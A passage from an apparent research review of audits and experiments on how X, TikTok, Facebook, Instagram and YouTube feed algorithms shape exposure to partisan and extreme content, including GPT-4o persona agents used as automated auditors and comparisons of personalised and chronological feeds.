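Pecher and colleagues summarise several academic studies of what platforms show new users, most of which measured party politics rather than extreme content. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) found that X favoured right-leaning posts for new accounts during the 2024 US election campaign, while accounts with an established leaning mostly saw posts from their own side. Another audit found that TikTok's recommendations leaned Republican during the same campaign, even for accounts trained on left-leaning videos. The study closest to the claims about extremism, Shin and Jitkajornwanich (2024), reported that TikTok drew users towards far-right videos they had not looked for.

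Nieman Lab's *In Germany, social media algorithms are pumping out huge amounts of far-right* (2025) describes a similar imbalance before Germany's February 2025 election. Nearly three quarters of the partisan posts that TikTok and X recommended favoured the AfD, which was polling at about a fifth of the vote. This share excludes the non-partisan posts in the feeds. Voting intentions are also a poor baseline, because AfD supporters may post far more than supporters of other parties.

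The left-leaning tilt that Pecher and colleagues found on TikTok in January 2026 contradicts the Republican tilt from 2024. TikTok or the news may have changed, and the two teams trained their accounts differently. Some of the same researchers reported in 2025 that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and the audits' findings stayed valid only for a short time.

Yan and Wu cite a 2025 study in which TikTok increasingly recommended similar videos to accounts interested in broad topics such as food or beauty. The study found no evidence of rabbit holes for narrower topics such as war or mental health.

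### AI agents that scroll in character

P3 Nyheter's finding that boys saw more politics than girls has at least two possible explanations. TikTok may treat an account differently because its owner is male, or the reporters may have scrolled differently when playing a boy.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* offers a way to tell these apart. The researchers wrote 14 personas based on census data and political surveys, and gave each one to GPT-4o as a fixed prompt. They used the model to choose whether each persona would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They ran 80 X accounts for each persona. Twenty had a profile that matched the persona, and the others changed one attribute that X could see or infer: age, gender or location.

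Let *Y*(*s*, *π*) be the average amount of some kind of content shown to accounts with profile *s* and behaviour *π*. Changing only the profile gives

effect of the profile = *Y*(*s*₁, *π*) − *Y*(*s*₀, *π*)

Many audits with scripted bots instead measure *Y*(*s*₁, *π*₁) − *Y*(*s*₀, *π*₀), because the "young" bot also behaves differently from the "old" one. In the Swedish case, an auditor would run the same persona on accounts registered as male and female. Any difference beyond chance would come from TikTok's response to the registered gender, including the effects of that response on the agents' later behaviour.

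A script can hold behaviour fixed too, for instance by watching every video for ten seconds whatever the account's declared age. But it can't easily react to a post it has never seen as a particular kind of person would. An agent could play a lonely teenager who likes fitness videos and is curious about a conspiracy theory but put off by Nazi slogans. Auditors could then measure how much extreme content such a person would meet, without recruiting real teenagers. Pecher and colleagues' accounts partly worked this way, since a language model judged each video but a simple rule decided how the account responded.

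The agents on X recorded more than 200,000 post views in November 2024. X's algorithmic feed contained a higher proportion of toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed of accounts that the agents followed. Right-leaning personas saw fewer left-leaning posts in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Age, gender and location had almost no effect on average, but they affected some personas, in different directions. An audit of young men in general could therefore find no effect even if X treated certain young men quite differently.

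GPT-4o may not behave like the people it imitates. The researchers point out that its biases should cancel out when they compare accounts with the same persona. That is right for estimates of a profile's effect, but the biases still affect how much extreme content an agent sees. If GPT-4o likes fewer extreme posts than a real teenager would, the feed will probably show it fewer.

The agents on X paused at every post while the model decided how to respond, so the pauses reflected computing time, not interest. On TikTok or Instagram, such a pause on a Nazi video could count as interest before the model has decided to ignore the video. Pecher and colleagues chose a faster speech-recognition program partly so that their accounts could react soon after a video began.

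The agents on X had also chosen accounts to follow before they started scrolling, so every condition in the experiment included a history. Auditors could measure the effect of history by running each persona on one account that keeps its history and on a series of new accounts, discarding each one after a few minutes.

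## Feeds with personalisation switched off

With a new account, researchers see only a few minutes of feed before the app starts to personalise it. They can also study personalisation by comparing feeds with it switched on and off. Some platforms let users switch it off, and Twitter did so for a random group of its users. Such a comparison measures the effect of personalisation relative to whatever feed replaces it.

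A chronological feed shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows. No algorithm ranks them, but feeds still differ because users follow different accounts. A popularity feed is strictly non-personalised because it shows the same widely viewed posts to everyone in the same location. A platform can also recommend nothing and leave the page empty until the user searches or follows a link.

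Whether a personalised feed is compared with a chronological feed or a popularity feed can reverse a result. Suppose that extreme posts make up 10 per cent of a chronological feed of the accounts someone follows, 6 per cent of their personalised feed and 1 per cent of the platform's most popular posts (all invented figures). Personalisation then reduces this person's exposure by four percentage points compared with the chronological feed, but raises it by five compared with the popularity feed. Only the comparison with the popularity feed comes close to measuring a history effect, because the chronological feed also uses data the platform has recorded about the user, namely the list of accounts they follow.

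The main experiments on X, Facebook and Instagram used feeds of followed accounts, so they measure what the algorithm adds to or removes from people's own choices.

### Posts that clash with people's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the algorithmic "For You" feed with the "Following" feed for 715 active X users in the United States. The researchers recruited the users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and recorded both feeds through a browser extension. News reports on the study in August 2026 said that X's algorithm learns what people hate and shows them more of it, which is more dramatic than what the study measured.

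Participants stated their own values in a survey, using a standard list of 19 values such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human ratings then identified the values each post expressed. The researchers looked only at posts from accounts each participant followed, and tested which values made X more likely to promote a post to the For You feed.

They compared the results with each person's own values using a rank correlation. This is +1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other.

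| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts that X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the posts X promoted from those accounts tended to conflict slightly with those values, with an average correlation of −0.15. In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the conflict is well supported only for Democrats.

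None of these figures measures anger. X was more likely to promote posts that expressed conformity to rules, security and tradition, and less likely to promote posts about caring or dependability. A post praising tradition may anger a reader who doesn't value it, or only bore them.

The researchers offer outrage as an explanation for the clash. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts to argue with them, X's algorithm could count those replies as interest and show them more such posts. Ziv Epstein called this a "feedback loop of outrage baiting" in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

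The evidence for this loop is thin. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement. The researchers had labelled data on 961 engagements by 149 people, so there were about 65 replies if the percentage refers to the same data. Epstein and colleagues write that future work must test the mechanism causally. Stanford's summary, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), goes further and says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts, which were much more common than replies, suggest the opposite.

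The negative correlation also doesn't prove that X had learned what each person dislikes. Epstein and colleagues seem to have estimated how strongly X promoted each value across many users at once. If X promoted posts about tradition and security to everyone, the correlation would be negative for people who care little about either, even without personalisation.

X's feed may have changed since 2024. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said in response to the study that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more provocative posts. He said X had recently given much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

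### Measuring anger directly

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on anger in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the posts in random order, with the two feeds mixed together. The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations.

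| What participants rated | Algorithmic feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all posts | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would mean that a random post from the algorithmic feed was angrier than one from the chronological feed about 63 per cent of the time. For partisanship, the figure would be about 57 per cent. Ratings from GPT-4 gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the participants' own politics explain the differences.

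Milli and colleagues measured partisanship as distance from the centre on a scale from "far left" to "far right". Average partisanship can rise when ordinary party-political posts replace neutral ones, even if the number of posts at either end of the scale stays the same. The result therefore doesn't establish that Twitter recommended more extreme content. The algorithm also both reordered posts from followed accounts and added posts from other accounts, and the result doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. Epstein and colleagues' comparison covers only the reordering.

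Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly 20 posts by how much the person said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but had about as much hostility towards the reader's political opponents. It was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from those opponents. A feed built on stated preferences could show more extreme posts to the few people who say they want them.

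A platform can also reduce hostility without turning personalisation off. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in the personalised X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The order of posts can therefore affect users' attitudes even when every feed is personalised.

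### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching the algorithm on had very different effects from switching it off. The researchers recruited active American users of X in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and about 85 per cent said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

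People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues than those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the policy and news questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations.

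Among people who switched the algorithm off, the same index changed by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. This comparison included 3,759 people, against 1,206 for switching on, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on party allegiance or affective polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because people follow accounts they find through the algorithm and keep following those accounts after they turn it off. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8 per cent of those who did not. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on whom people followed.

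An algorithmic feed can change which accounts people follow, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses a chronological feed as a baseline. After seven weeks with X's algorithm, people's chronological feeds had 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched to it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). Most X users have had the algorithm for much longer. Comparing their two feeds today leaves out any effect it has already had on which accounts they follow, so the comparison probably understates the algorithm's total effect.

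The asymmetry may have other explanations. People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't change the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits such as a desire for control. Seven weeks may also be too short to undo the effects of several years.

The browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some of the participants:

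| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, but the algorithm favoured conservative posts more. It raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents.

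If the algorithm had only given people more of what they already liked, Democrats should have seen a smaller share of conservative posts. The rightward shift in both groups therefore looks more like a structural effect, similar to the drift that Brown and colleagues found on YouTube. One possible cause is that conservative posts attracted more engagement across X, which would make the algorithm promote them widely. The algorithm did personalise its promotion of activists' posts, giving a bigger boost in both groups to those from the user's own side.

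Gauthier and colleagues measured political leaning and type of account, not extremity, so their results don't show whether more partisan activists and fewer news organisations meant more extreme content. An activist posting about tax cuts and one posting about racial purity would both count as conservative activists.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a later audit of X, compared left- and right-leaning sock puppets with balanced accounts instead of with a chronological feed. Left-leaning puppets saw the users most amplified for them about 37 per cent more than balanced accounts did, and right-leaning puppets saw theirs 30 per cent more. This is closer to a history effect, since X ranked posts for every account and the accounts differed in their politics. The result again concerns partisanship, and the users most amplified for right-leaning puppets included a satirist and a conservative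 commentator.

### Twitter's control group

Twitter had run the largest experiment of this kind years earlier. When it introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological one. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used this group to measure how the algorithm affected the audience for posts by 3,634 politicians' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. Their measure was:

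amplification = (share of personalised users who saw the posts ÷ share of chronological users who saw them) − 1

A value of 100 per cent means that the algorithm doubled a party's audience. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Britain, the figures were 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. The algorithm generally amplified parties further from the centre, such as the AfD in Germany and Vox in Spain, less than moderate parties in the same country.

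Of all the results from the feed experiments, the one for these parties comes closest to testing exposure to extreme content, and it is evidence against the idea that Twitter gave extreme parties a special advantage. But the measure counts how many people saw at least one post, not how many posts each person saw. Suppose 1,000 AfD supporters each saw one of the party's posts a day in a chronological feed and ten a day in a personalised one. The party's audience would be the same size in both, so its measured amplification would be zero. If personalisation mainly gives more extreme content to people who already like it, as the experiments with YouTube bots suggest, this measure would largely miss the effect.

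Elected politicians are also a small and fairly restrained part of political Twitter. Huszár and colleagues also examined news outlets and, using one set of media ratings, found more amplification for partisan American outlets than for centrist ones. They stress that partisan reporting is different from extreme ideology. They expect their figures to understate the algorithm's effects, because users with chronological feeds still saw posts that other people had found through the algorithm and shared.

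### Less abuse but more untrustworthy content on Facebook

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to run a similar experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months, while others kept the usual algorithm. The study had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

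Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook's chronological feed, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Users also saw more political content, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. These changes had no detectable effect on polarisation or other key attitudes. For Instagram, the original study's abstract reports an increase in untrustworthy content, but Iyer says the change wasn't statistically significant.

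A study that combined these measures into one score for "harmful content" might have found no change. The chronological feed would have looked better than the algorithm in a study that measured only incivility, and worse in one that measured only untrustworthy sources. We can't learn much about extreme content from either measure, because a white nationalist can write politely and a false story about a celebrity needn't be political.

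The increase in untrustworthy content may have little to do with personalisation. Facebook's ranking system also demotes sources that the company considers unreliable. A strictly chronological feed has no demotion, so switching to one removes both personalised ranking and some of the company's moderation. An experiment that isolated personalisation would have to keep the demotion in place.

Facebook also changed that policy during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, report that Meta made 63 emergency changes to its news feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes made the algorithmic feed look better than it would have in normal times. In separate data from Meta, the researchers found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in the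 months after the election.

The algorithmic feed had 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or 59.1 per cent as much. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's level by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, then without them it would have had roughly 78 per cent as much as the chronological feed (59.1 ÷ 0.76). It would still have had less untrustworthy content, but by about 22 per cent instead of 41.

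This is only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes covered only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also suspect that false claims surged after the election, which would have hidden some of the changes' effect. The changes would have had to cut untrustworthy content by about 41 per cent to eliminate the algorithm's advantage.

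### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

People in the European Union can turn personalisation off without joining an experiment. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour.

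The article requires platforms to offer a non-personalised feed but not to make it the default, so people who never open the settings keep their personalised feeds. It also lets platforms decide what to show instead, and their choices differ. TikTok offers videos that are popular in the user's area and around the world. Meta lets people see posts in chronological order from accounts they follow. YouTube's homepage can become empty.

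Users may also find it hard to stay on the feed they chose. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a simple way to choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice when they close and reopen the app. If an app returns to the personalised feed without notice, auditors could also record personalised posts while believing that they had turned personalisation off.

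Turning personalisation off produces a different baseline on each of the three platforms. On Facebook, a person who follows extremist pages may still see plenty of extreme posts without any profiling. On TikTok, the same person would see much the same videos as their neighbours, so TikTok's non-personalised feed is the most useful for estimating the effect of a user's history. An auditor could train an account on extreme videos, record its For You feed, turn personalisation off and record the feed again. This method would also avoid the difficulty with new TikTok accounts.

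Even so, a popularity feed ignores the user's history and also ranks videos differently from the personalised feed. Extreme videos with small audiences would rarely be popular enough to appear in it, although an ordinary recommender might still show some of them to a new user. An auditor who found almost no extreme videos in the popularity feed could therefore attribute nearly all of the account's exposure to personalisation, when part of the difference came from the change in ranking method.

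### YouTube's empty homepage

YouTube used to show everyone recommendations on its homepage. In August 2023, it announced that it would stop doing so for people who had turned off their watch history and had no significant earlier history. The company said the change was meant to make clear which features depend on watch history. Chouaki and colleagues found that the homepage is now empty in new browsers too.

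A user with an empty homepage sees no extreme videos there. But up-next recommendations, subscriptions and links from other sites can still lead them to extremist channels.

The change removes half of an auditor's comparison. A user without a history now gets no recommendations, so the extreme share for that user is undefined rather than zero.

Auditors can avoid this problem by having the comparison browser watch one harmless video first, as Chouaki and colleagues did with a sports clip, but even one video may change the homepage considerably. In Le Merrer and colleagues' test with children's videos, most of the change came within the first three videos. To take invented figures, if 2 per cent of recommendations on the old, unpersonalised homepage were extreme, and one football clip filled half of the page with football, displacing everything else equally, the extreme share would fall to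 1 per cent. For an account with an extreme history and an extreme share of 10 per cent, the history would then appear to add nine percentage points instead of eight.

The error could be larger with a political clip and could go in either direction. Auditors can at least measure how much the first video matters by starting comparison browsers on different topics, such as football, cooking and pop music, and reporting the results separately. Logged-out audits of the up-next list don't need this workaround.
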